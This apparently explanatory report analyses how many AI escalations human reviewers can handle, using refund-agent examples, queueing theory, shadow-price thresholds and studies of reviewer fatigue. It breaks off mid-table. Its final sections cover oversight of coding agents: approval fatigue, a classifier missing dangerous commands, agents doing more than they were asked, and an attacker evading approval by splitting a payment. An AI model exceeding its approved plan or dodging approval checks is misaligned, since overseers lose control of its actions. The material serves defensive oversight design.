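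Raising the threshold also changes the mix of cases. If the riskiest requests take longest to review, the quicker cases drop out first, so review hours fall by a smaller percentage than the number of cases.

An AI's failed attempt may add work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared customer service chats that a worker took over from an AI agent with similar chats that a worker handled throughout, using data from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in August 2024. The chats that workers took over lasted 19.1% longer when monitoring software escalated them because the problem was beyond the AI's abilities, 40.8% longer when it escalated them because the customer was frustrated or sceptical, and 9.5% longer when workers stepped in on their own initiative.

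These durations include the AI's part of the chat, and workers averaged about three open chats at once, so the extra working time may be smaller. Workers sent fewer messages in chats with frustrated customers than after other escalations. Because Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one, their results mainly reflect the effect of a handover, not how much harder escalated cases are than the ones the AI settles. The 2024 system also passed 65% of its chats to people, far more than the refund agent does.

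### Shifts, peaks and specialists

Erlang C assumes that the whole review team is always working. If one of the six refund reviewers takes a break, capacity drops to 60 cases an hour, which equals the number that arrive at an escalation rate of 10%. Unstaffed nights reduce capacity far more. If the agent receives 600 requests an hour around the clock but the team works only eight hours a day, the reviewers can handle 576 of the 14,400 daily requests, so the escalation rate can be at most 4%.

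Demand also changes during the day. Suppose the agent receives 400 requests an hour in the morning and 800 in the afternoon. The average is still 600, for which Erlang C predicts a wait of 2.9 minutes at a 10% escalation rate. But in the afternoon, 80 cases an hour reach a team that can finish 72. After four hours the backlog has grown by 32 cases, and a new case waits nearly half an hour. Call centres have long planned for such peaks by forecasting the arrival rate for each period and then working out how many staff it needs. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008) describes this practice and uses quarter-hourly records from a US bank's call centre.

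Specialist reviewers lengthen waits by dividing the queue. Suppose only two of the six reviewers can approve large refunds, which account for 20 of the 60 escalations an hour, and the other four handle the remaining 40. Both groups still have a utilisation of 0.83, but large refunds wait 11.4 minutes on average and the others 4.9, compared with 2.9 minutes when anyone can take any case. Waits grow because reviewers in one group can sit idle while cases wait for the other. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues illustrate the effect with the extreme case of a separate queue for each worker, which would bring the refund team's average wait to 25 minutes. A company can avoid some of the extra waiting by letting its specialists take ordinary cases when they are free.

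Waiting can also create more arrivals. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines call centres for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where many callers who give up ring again. Erlang-A, a standard extension of Erlang's model, allows for callers giving up but assumes that they never ring again, so it underestimates the staff needed. The refund team faces the same risk if customers submit a second request while the first is waiting. At an escalation rate of 10%, one duplicate for every five escalated cases would fill the team's capacity.

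### When one cause affects many cases

The most serious omission is that escalations often share a cause. Poisson arrivals describe customers who act independently. If a courier's depot floods, hundreds of customers may ask for refunds on the same morning, and the same strange tracking data may give all their requests high risk scores. A software update that shifts the agent's scores could also cause a surge in escalations without any change in demand. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many Waymo robotaxis to request remote help at about the same time.

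Suppose the refund team normally receives 60 cases an hour, but once in each 40-hour week a single cause sends it 100 extra cases within a few minutes. The extra cases raise the average only to 62.5 an hour and utilisation from 0.83 to 0.87. A planner who put that average into Erlang C would expect a mean wait of 4.2 minutes.

The team can finish only 12 more cases an hour than normally arrive, so it needs more than eight working hours to clear the extra 100. A case that arrives just after the surge waits about 83 minutes. About 600 of the week's 2,500 cases arrive during the surge or before the queue has recovered, and they wait more than 40 minutes on average. The mean wait for the whole week is about 13 minutes, three times the planner's figure. The planner's figure is too low because it uses a weekly average, which spreads the surge over 40 hours, including hours when reviewers were idle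 and could not work ahead.

A company can check its own records for this pattern. With Poisson arrivals, the variance of the hourly count equals its mean. If 60 cases arrive in an average hour, the standard deviation should be about 7.7, and only about one hour in twenty should fall outside the range from 45 to 75. Wider swings suggest overdispersion, the term *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) uses for demand more volatile than planners anticipated. Daily peaks also cause wide swings, so the company should compare the same hour on different days.

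Bartolucci and Vivo suggest Kingman's approximation for irregular arrivals. It adapts the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula by replacing the 1 in the variability factor with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. If cases came in groups of random size, averaging ten, the squared coefficient could be 19. With exponentially distributed review times, the variability factor would then be 10 instead of 1, and a lone reviewer's cases would wait about ten times as long at the same utilisation.

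*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies remote support centres for driverless cars, where requests arrive in batches. In the design it considers, a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its current state to the centre and asks for help. Software simulates many ways the situation could unfold, and a pool of human operators receives all of these scenarios at once. The paper shows that when batches are large, the number of operators has to grow in proportion to the batch size. The savings from the square-root rule disappear because the fluctuations of cases that arrive together do not cancel out. To clear 100 extra cases within an hour while 60 others arrive, the refund company would need 14 reviewers instead of six, and on an ordinary day they would be busy little more than a third of the time.

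## What is the best threshold when reviewer time is scarce?

Chow's rule includes the cost of the reviewer's time but not the cost of delaying other cases, which can be far greater when reviewers are near full capacity. If a wrong refund decision costs €200 and a review costs €3, the agent would escalate 20% of requests under this rule, far more than six reviewers can handle.

### The shadow price of capacity

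Wang and Rachev add the missing cost. In their model, the system should escalate a case when

expected cost of acting alone ≥ review fee + shadow price of capacity.

The shadow price of capacity is the future cost of delay that one more case in the review queue would cause. Economists use the term "shadow price" for the value of a scarce resource that has no market price, which here is reviewers' time. Let *V*(*q*) be the total cost a company can expect from now on when *q* cases are waiting or under review. With *p* for the probability of an error, *L* for its cost and *c* for the review fee, the condition becomes

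*p* × *L* ≥ *c* + *V*(*q* + 1) − *V*(*q*).

Chow's rule is the special case in which the shadow price is zero, which would be right if a reviewer were always available or if waiting caused no loss. A company that pays reviewers by the shift rather than by the case could instead set the fee to zero, because the shadow price already reflects their limited time. Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers sometimes err, a review prevents less than *p* × *L* of expected loss.

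The refund team's example shows how much the shadow price can matter. Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 11.5% sends reviewers nine more requests an hour, each with an 8% chance of a wrong decision. Reviewers catch 0.72 more errors an hour, worth €144, and spend 45 more minutes on reviews, worth €27. But customers' combined waiting time rises by about 17.5 hours for every hour the team works. The nine extra cases account for less than three of those hours, and the rest comes from the other 60 cases, which each wait about 15 minutes longer.

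If an hour's delay costs the company €2, the extra waiting costs €35 and the higher escalation rate, 11.5%, saves more than it costs. At €10 an hour, the waiting costs €175 and the company should stay at 10%. The two rates break even at about €6.70 an hour. Few companies will know their cost of delay precisely, but a company that chooses 11.5% is acting as if it were below €6.70 an hour.

### How the threshold rises with the backlog

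The calculation above compares long-run averages, but at any moment the shadow price depends on how many cases are already in the queue. Wang and Rachev show that the best threshold never falls as the backlog grows, provided that each additional case in the backlog adds at least as much loss as the one before. The shadow price then rises with the backlog, so an escalation has to prevent a larger expected loss to be worthwhile, and only riskier cases qualify. Part of their proof is informal, but the result is standard for queues that can turn customers away.

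The equations for a six-server queue give the refund team's shadow prices. The table below assumes that an error costs €200, a review costs €3, and each hour of delay, including review time, costs €10. It also assumes that the agent escalates 10% of later requests.

| Backlog when the request arrives | Delay added for all customers | Shadow price | Best threshold | Share of requests to escalate |
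|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 hours | €1.30 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.84 hours | €8.40 | 0.06 | 11.5% |
| 20 | 1.5 hours | €15 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 40 | 3.2 hours | €32 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 60 | 4.8 hours | €48 | 0.26 | 4% |

A request that joins a backlog of 20 gets a decision in less than 18 minutes on average, but escalating it adds 90 minutes of delay in total because later requests wait longer too. Once all six reviewers are busy, the threshold rises by about 0.04 for every ten cases in the backlog. The added delays listed for long backlogs are somewhat too high, since an agent that followed the table would escalate fewer than 10% of requests when the backlog is long and clear the queue sooner. Wang and Rachev suggest storing thresholds in a table like this one, so that the system only has to look up the threshold for the current backlog.

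Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, independently reached the same rule while studying who should receive a treatment when capacity is limited. In one of their examples, a company can send a support ticket to ordinary staff or to a specialist with a queue. The best policy sends it to the specialist only if the expected benefit exceeds the "dynamic shadow cost", which depends on the queue. They warn that a system that counts only the customer's own wait will admit customers who benefit slightly, and these may crowd out customers who would benefit a great deal. They also provide a method for estimating the dynamic shadow cost from a company's past records.

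A rough estimate of how scarce reviewer time is can also work well. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) use the length of the queue as this estimate. Their system sends a post to reviewers if the harm that a review could prevent, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. It needs no forecast of traffic or staffing. They argue that the fixed thresholds platforms typically use can send reviewers too many borderline posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones.

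Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its average loss compared with an idealised benchmark that also has limited capacity. Under their rule, this loss grows no faster than the square root of the time that posts stay in circulation. If a platform relies on software alone or sends every post to reviewers, the loss can grow in proportion to that time.

Bartolucci and Vivo find the same effect of congestion in a model where people check drafts written by AI. As the queue grows, it becomes rational to check only riskier drafts and to spend less time on each one.

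A single value for a person's time may be too simple when that person supervises several agents on different tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that the best question to answer next depends on the other questions waiting. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. They also found that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. They give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short.

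### When the model becomes less reliable

A model can become less reliable when, for example, fraudsters change tactics or customers start asking for different things. The same risk score then corresponds to a higher chance of error. Wang and Rachev call this reliability drift. They note that a corrected model may take hours or weeks to arrive, so the company has to manage with the faulty one until then.

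Drift has two opposing effects on the best threshold. It makes every case riskier for the AI to settle alone, which is a reason to escalate more. But if the drift is likely to last, many later cases will also need review, so reviewers' time becomes more valuable. That is a reason to escalate less. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

Suppose the refund team has a backlog of 20 when the agent's chance of error doubles on every request. A request with an 8% chance of error was just below the threshold of 9%, so the agent would have settled it alone. The chance is now 16%, and settling the request alone costs €32 on average. A review costs €18 at the old shadow price, so the agent should escalate the request unless the shadow price has risen by more than €14.

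Wang and Rachev expect the added risk to dominate in fields such as fraud detection and health care, where a missed problem does far more harm than a delay. Their formal condition is much stricter than the refund calculation because it compares the smallest increase in expected error cost at any risk score with the largest increase in the shadow price at any backlog.

The paper's own simulation fails this condition if the shadow price rises at all. The simulation's expected cost of acting alone is proportional to the square of the risk score, so a case with a score of zero becomes no riskier during drift. The threshold still fell in the simulation, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. But a company whose reviewers are already close to capacity can't assume that escalating more is the right response to drift. The rule also requires separate monitoring to detect when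 the system's reliability has changed.

### How much does a moving threshold save?

Wang and Rachev simulated a content moderation team that receives ten posts a minute and has five reviewers, who each finish 1.2 posts a minute. (The paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, but five times 1.2 is six.) After an average of about 20 minutes of normal operation, the model becomes unreliable for about five minutes. During that time, the penalty for letting the model settle a post alone doubles. Wang and Rachev compared three policies.

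| Threshold | Average cost | Average backlog | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Follows the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Follows the backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Adjusting the threshold to the backlog accounts for 97% of the reported saving. Adjusting it to reliability as well reduces the cost by only another 0.95, but cuts severe errors by almost half.

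However, the fixed threshold looks like a weak baseline. Wang and Rachev attribute part of its cost to massive queues during busy spells, yet its average backlog was only 0.22 posts, far below the averages for the other two. Such a small backlog means the system escalated fewer than 3% of posts and left reviewers idle most of the time. Wang and Rachev report searching for the fixed threshold with the lowest cost, but the costs they state suggest that a much better one exists.

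A fixed threshold of 0.3 would escalate 42% of posts, or 4.2 a minute, which the team could handle. Errors would cost about 12.5 a minute, review fees 8.4 and waiting 2.2, for a total of about 23. That is less than any of the three reported costs, including the cost of the policy that should be optimal. The same calculation gives about 57 for a fixed threshold with an average backlog of 0.22, close to the reported 58.37, so a difference in units does not explain the gap. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much a moving threshold saves.

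In the refund case, adjusting the threshold to the backlog saves less than 1% on an ordinary day. With the costs in the table of shadow prices, the best fixed threshold escalates about 10.7% of requests, and errors, reviews and delay together cost about €1,372 an hour. Adjusting the threshold according to the table lowers that total to about €1,361.

The moving threshold helps much more when demand changes. If requests rise from 600 to 900 an hour, a fixed threshold that escalates 10% makes the backlog grow by 18 cases an hour. With the moving threshold, the backlog levels off at roughly 30 to 45 cases, because by then the agent is escalating only 8% of requests, or 72 an hour, which is as many as the team can finish. Raising the threshold so that fewer cases join a long queue is called load shedding. Escalating 8% leaves about 10.7 errors an hour unreviewed, while escalating 10% would leave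 8.5.

### Fixed thresholds, quotas and moving thresholds

A company can also limit the number of reviews. It could allow the refund agent 60 escalations an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, and reserve them for the riskiest requests. The length of the period matters. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), who work on fraud review, point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that balancing analysts' work over a month is not the same as balancing it every day. They divide cases into batches and set a limit for each analyst in each batch.

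The next table compares a fixed threshold, an hourly quota and a threshold that changes with the backlog as in the table of shadow prices. It uses the earlier example of a day with 400 requests an hour for four hours in the morning and 800 an hour for four hours in the afternoon. The figures for the changing threshold are approximate.

| Rule | Escalations per hour, morning | Escalations per hour, afternoon | Unreviewed errors in the day | Growth in backlog, afternoon |
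|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold (riskiest 10%) | 40 | 80 | 45 | 32 cases |
| Quota (riskiest 60 each hour) | 60 | 60 | 52 | none |
| Threshold that follows the backlog | 68 | 76 | 41 | 17 cases |

The fixed threshold and the hourly quota both send reviewers 480 cases during the day, but the quota lets about six more errors through. In the morning, the agent fills the quota with requests that have only a 5% chance of error, and in the afternoon it has no room for some that have a 20% chance. However, the hourly quota keeps the backlog from growing. If the company applied the quota to the whole day instead, the agent would send the riskiest 480 requests, the same ones the fixed threshold selects, and the afternoon backlog would return.

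The moving threshold leaves the fewest errors unreviewed, mainly because it escalates about 100 more cases in the morning, when reviewers would otherwise have time to spare.

Quotas are also harder to apply than they look in the table, because the agent can't know early in an hour which of that hour's requests will be the riskiest. It could hold every request until the hour ends, but that would delay all the customers. Or it could escalate requests above a threshold until the quota runs out. With the 10% threshold, it would use up an afternoon hour's quota in 45 minutes and settle every request in the last 15 minutes without review, however risky.

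Alves and colleagues' system waits for a full batch of cases. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly, and another estimates how likely the software is to do so. An optimiser then assigns all the cases at once, within each analyst's limit. The researchers tested the system on a public dataset of bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts. The system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods, but in one of the six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random.

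These experiments are about which analyst should review which case. They provide little evidence about how many cases to review, because the researchers fixed the analysts' share at about nine alerts in ten. The model also has no backlog, so an analyst who falls behind in one batch does not start the next with unfinished work.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies teams in which each person or model must handle a fixed share of cases over time. The best policy subtracts a constant penalty, called a shadow price, from each member's expected accuracy on a case and assigns the case to the member with the highest result. A person with a small share and valuable skills has a high penalty, so the system saves that person for cases where those skills matter most.

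Nobody knows in advance how much a review should have to improve the expected result to justify escalation, so Wu and colleagues estimate this with a virtual queue, a running count of how far each quota has been exceeded. With a 10% quota for human reviewers, each escalation adds 0.9 to the count and every other case subtracts 0.1, but the count never drops below zero. The higher the count, the more improvement the system requires before it escalates a case. This works like a threshold that rises with the backlog, except that the virtual queue measures escalations against an allowance, while the backlog measures the work actually waiting. If two refund reviewers go home ill, the backlog grows but the virtual queue does not change.

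Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* that filling a team's capacity with the highest-scoring cases can be a mistake when other work competes for the same staff. They study services in which software flags people who may need help, while others ask for help without being flagged.

In one example, 100 people share 20 places. A flagged person has a 60% chance of requesting a place, and anyone else has a 10% chance. If there are too many requests, the service chooses among them at random. Flagging the riskiest 20% of people produces exactly 20 requests. Flagging the riskiest 30% produces 25, but the 20 people served have slightly greater needs on average, because flagged people crowd out lower-risk people who asked unprompted. The improvement is little more than 1%.

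Chan and colleagues found much larger differences in a simulation that used patient records from eight New York hospitals. Software warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a physician assistant had time to check only some of 200 patients in a shift. Fixed thresholds that a hospital might choose from the model's accuracy alone identified up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time than the best threshold for the available capacity. Matching the number of alerts to the assistant's capacity worked well when capacity was high but less well when it was low.

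If only the agent can send cases to the refund reviewers, no other cases compete for their time, and the best policy in Chan and colleagues' model is to fill their capacity with the riskiest cases. If customers can also demand a human decision, the best policy in the model would be to escalate more cases than the team can handle. That policy does not suit the refund team, because the model covers a single period with no queue, whereas the team's excess cases would still be waiting the next hour. The company would do better to have its reviewers take the riskiest cases first.

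### When no threshold is good enough

Even a moving threshold cannot meet an error limit that requires more reviews than the team can do. Wang and Rachev call the point where this happens the capacity boundary. For the refund company, a 0.5% limit on the unreviewed error rate is beyond that boundary, because the agent would have to escalate 120 requests an hour. With six reviewers and the current risk scores, the lowest unreviewed error rate the company can sustain is about 0.9%.

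The boundary is harder to see when reliability varies, because it depends on the long-run average number of reviews that the limit requires. Suppose the agent normally has to escalate 60 requests an hour to stay within its limit, but 150 an hour when it is unreliable. If it is unreliable 20% of the time, the average is 78 an hour. A team that can review more than 60 requests an hour but fewer than 78 will keep up on most days, but its backlog will grow over time.

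If the agent is unreliable only 10% of the time, the average is 69 cases an hour, and the team can keep up in the long run. But an eight-hour spell of unreliability would add 624 cases to the backlog, and the team would need 52 working hours to clear them once the agent recovered. A company that is inside the boundary on average may therefore still have to choose between very long waits and temporarily breaching its limit.

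A team can stay inside the boundary and still be too small. A seventh refund reviewer would allow an escalation rate of 11.5% without long waits. If errors cost €200 each, that reviewer would prevent €144 of errors an hour for about €36 in wages. A shadow price that stays high for weeks is a sign that hiring would pay for itself.

Outside the boundary, Wang and Rachev advise managers to stop adjusting the threshold and either hire more reviewers or accept fewer requests.

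## Do busy reviewers still catch errors?

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers correct every mistake they see. Wang and Rachev suggest that reviewers may become less accurate as the backlog grows. If they do, sending them more cases can let more errors through.

Suppose that when the agent escalates 10% of requests, the refund reviewers correct 90% of the wrong decisions they receive (their catch rate). They receive about 15.8 wrong decisions an hour and miss 1.6. Another 5.7 errors go unreviewed, so about 7.25 errors an hour get through. Raising the escalation rate to 11.5% reduces the unreviewed errors to 4.95 an hour. But if the heavier load lowers the catch rate to 85%, reviewers miss 2.5 of the 16.6 wrong decisions they receive, and the total rises to 7.43.

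The nine extra reviews add only 0.7 errors to the queue, while the lower catch rate applies to every error in it. The next table shows how far the catch rate would have to fall from 90% before each increase in escalations stopped helping.

| Change in escalation rate | Errors reaching reviewers per hour | Catch rate at which the change stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 9.6 to 14.4 | 60% |
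| 8% to 10% | 14.4 to 15.8 | 82% |
| 10% to 11.5% | 15.8 to 16.6 | 86% |

The riskiest requests are worth escalating even to tired reviewers, but a drop of four percentage points cancels the benefit of the last step.

The drop in accuracy under a heavier caseload adds to the shadow price of capacity. If nine extra cases an hour lower the catch rate by five points, each extra case causes reviewers to miss about 0.09 errors in other cases, while reviewing it prevents only about 0.07. At €200 per error, each extra case costs about €18 in missed errors and saves about €14, before counting wages or waiting.

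Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. Under the rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), a system should hand a case to a reviewer whose accuracy changes over time only if the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be right at that moment. If the system has an 8% chance of error on a request, reviewers who catch 90% of errors are more accurate than the system only if they wrongly reverse fewer than about 8% of its correct decisions. If the chance of error is 40%, they can wrongly reverse up to 60% and still be at least as accurate as the system.

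When a reviewer misses an error, often nobody catches it later. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food assistance payments in which software flags likely errors. The combined process was more vulnerable to reviewers failing to correct flagged cases than to the software missing errors. Unflagged cases could still go through ordinary review, but nobody checked flagged cases again after the first review.

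### Does accuracy fall as the caseload grows?

Accuracy can fall even if nobody gets tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer stops checking a draft when a further minute would cost the rest of the queue more than it would save in errors. Their formulas imply that every reviewed draft keeps the same remaining chance of error,

θ / (κ × *K*),

where θ is the cost to the queue of an hour of the reviewer's time, κ is the rate at which checking removes errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that escapes. In one example, a riskier mix of drafts raises utilisation from 50% to 62%, and this remaining risk goes from 11% to 33%. For a draft that starts with a 60% chance of error, the best review time drops from 52 minutes to 18, and the catch rate from 82% to 45%. The figures are illustrative, but they show that accuracy could fall well before a team reaches full capacity.

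Radiology offers some of the best evidence on real reviewers, and it is mixed. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues examined brain and spine scans read at a large US academic hospital between 2014 and 2020. Radiology Business reports 1.59 errors per 1,000 scans for doctors who read 26 or fewer scans in a shift and 2.58 for those who read more. Busy shifts may have brought harder scans, so volume may not explain the whole difference. The hospital's records also include only errors that someone later noticed.

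Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not change across 200 women read in a row without a 20-minute break. False alarms became rarer, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the study, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women at the start and end of a batch can't explain the drop in recalls.

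Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which cancer detections fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. In both studies, readers seem to become less willing to raise an alarm as a session goes on. Whether this causes more misses depends on how cautious they were at the start.

The English specialists set their own pace and chose when to take breaks, which a refund team near full capacity cannot do. Each refund reviewer has an average of ten free minutes an hour at 83% utilisation, but only two and a half at 96%. Losing the time to pause may do more harm than a long run of cases. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits shifts to 12 hours and requires rest between them. The rate of corrections to emergency reports there stayed stable late in the night shift, which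 is consistent with this explanation. However, doctors read fewer reports an hour at night, 20 against 26 by day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds fatigue into the escalation rule. It simulated reviewers who become more accurate over the first few cases and then less accurate with each further case. The system learned to account for this when deciding which cases to escalate, and it was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets. But the paper assumed a steep decline. On one dataset, reviewers' accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and fell towards 40% to 50% in a session of up to 200 reviews, while the mammography specialists showed no loss of cancer detection over the same number. A company that used such a steep curve without checking it against its own reviewers could raise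 its threshold unnecessarily.

### When few cases in the queue are wrong

Lowering the threshold also raises the share of correct decisions in the review queue. At an escalation rate of 4%, 40% of the refund decisions that reach reviewers are wrong. That share is 26% at an escalation rate of 10%, and it would be 16% at 20%. If reviewers saw every request, only 3.6% of the decisions would be wrong.

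People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. In earlier experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets were rare.

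Professionals were not significantly less prone to the effect than novices. However, small studies found larger effects than big ones, so the average may be too high. The effect was also stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and many reviewers do not get that feedback at work.

In most of these experiments, targets made up 2% to 5% of cases, far below the 26% of cases in the refund queue that are errors, so the effect is probably weaker in the queue. It could grow as the agent improves. If a new model made half as many errors at every level of risk and the company kept escalating 10% of requests to keep reviewers busy, the agent would be wrong in only 13% of the cases they saw. Raising the threshold would keep the share of errors in the queue higher and give reviewers more time for each case.

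Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on image labelling, found that combining several people's judgements made misses more common when 10% of images were targets. This happens when each person misses more than half of the targets. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65% and takes three times as much reviewer time. Seeded errors may help reviewers stay alert, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of target that were seeded.

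### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A coding agent that asks permission for each command sends its user many requests, nearly all for safe commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people's decisions with those of an automated classifier screening the same commands.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

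| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The human testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

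The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a deleted file than a developer would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. People may do worse with subtler problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

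Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers. Testers who approve prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic does not explain how the experimenters chose when to make each swap. Growing fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

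The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, so the 89% catch rate is hard to judge without knowing how many safe commands the tested classifier blocks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that frequent approval requests wear people down but points out that the classifier lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

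The experiment was about frequent small prompts that people answer in the middle of other work. Refund reviewers do nothing else, spend five minutes on each case, and find that one case in four is wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about their catch rate, but strong evidence against setting the threshold so low that people have to approve almost everything.

### Harm in real coding sessions

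Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

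These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how common serious harm was across all sessions. Suppose each method had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 with the classifier. At these percentages, about six sessions with manual approval and seven with the classifier would be harmful, reversing the ranking. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison fits the experiment's result but adds little evidence that the classifier caused the difference.

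### Fewer, larger questions

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single command, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. However, most single commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found an error. Anthropic did not report a test with dangerous steps hidden in plans, so the share that people would catch is unknown.

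There are still good reasons to expect reviewers to make better decisions when they review a whole plan instead of individual commands. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 100 commands could instead spend more than eight minutes on one plan. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

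A single command can also give even an attentive reviewer too little information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in use show only a raw command on one line. More informative displays, such as a plan or a list of changes to a file, appear with less common kinds of request.

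Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. Software therefore has to check the agent's later actions against the approved plan and escalate any that depart from it.

The remaining questions must also cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached this conclusion from simulations in which each prompt made a user more likely to approve the next, although the ranking of policies depended on how quickly the simulated users tired. In another test, an attacker avoided approval every time by splitting a payment into small pieces. A limit on the combined amount stopped the attack. A refund agent that scores each request separately would have the same weakness if a customer divided one large claim into several small ones.

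The refund company could also combine related cases into one question. If a flooded depot causes 100 escalations, reviewing them separately takes more than eight hours of staff time. One reviewer could instead spend half an hour finding out which parcels the flood affected and then approve those refunds together. A second reviewer should check the decision, because a mistake could affect all 100 customers. Both steps together would still take far less time than reviewing each case separately.

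## How do deployers choose their escalation rates?

A company can start from the error rate it will tolerate, the size of its review team, or a comparison of what errors and reviews cost. The starting point it chooses then determines the other quantities. For example, capping the refund agent's unreviewed error rate at 0.5% means escalating 20% of requests and employing at least eleven reviewers. Keeping six reviewers and average waits below five minutes means escalating about 10.6% of requests and accepting an error rate of about 1%. If each error costs €50, comparing costs leads to escalating 11.5% of requests, which means either accepting long waits or adding a seventh reviewer.

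Deployers have started from different considerations. Anthropic weighed missed dangers against needless interruptions when it designed Claude Code's auto mode. U.S. Bank limited its money-laundering alerts to the number its investigators could handle. The robotaxi company Waymo has published the size of its remote assistance team, but that doesn't show whether it first set the team size or the rate at which cars ask for help. None of the three is known to have started by choosing an error rate it would tolerate, as much of the research on selective prediction does.

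Some deployers set conditions for handing a case to a person instead of choosing a rate. Alibaba's customer-service system, for example, handed over chats when the AI couldn't handle the request or the customer was frustrated, and people ended up taking 65% of the chats. A company that works this way has to test its conditions on past cases, or it will discover the reviewers' workload only after launch.

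### Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic described the two-stage classifier that screens actions in auto mode. The first stage is a fast filter that outputs yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Anything it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons over the same information before deciding.

| | Filter alone | Filter and reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
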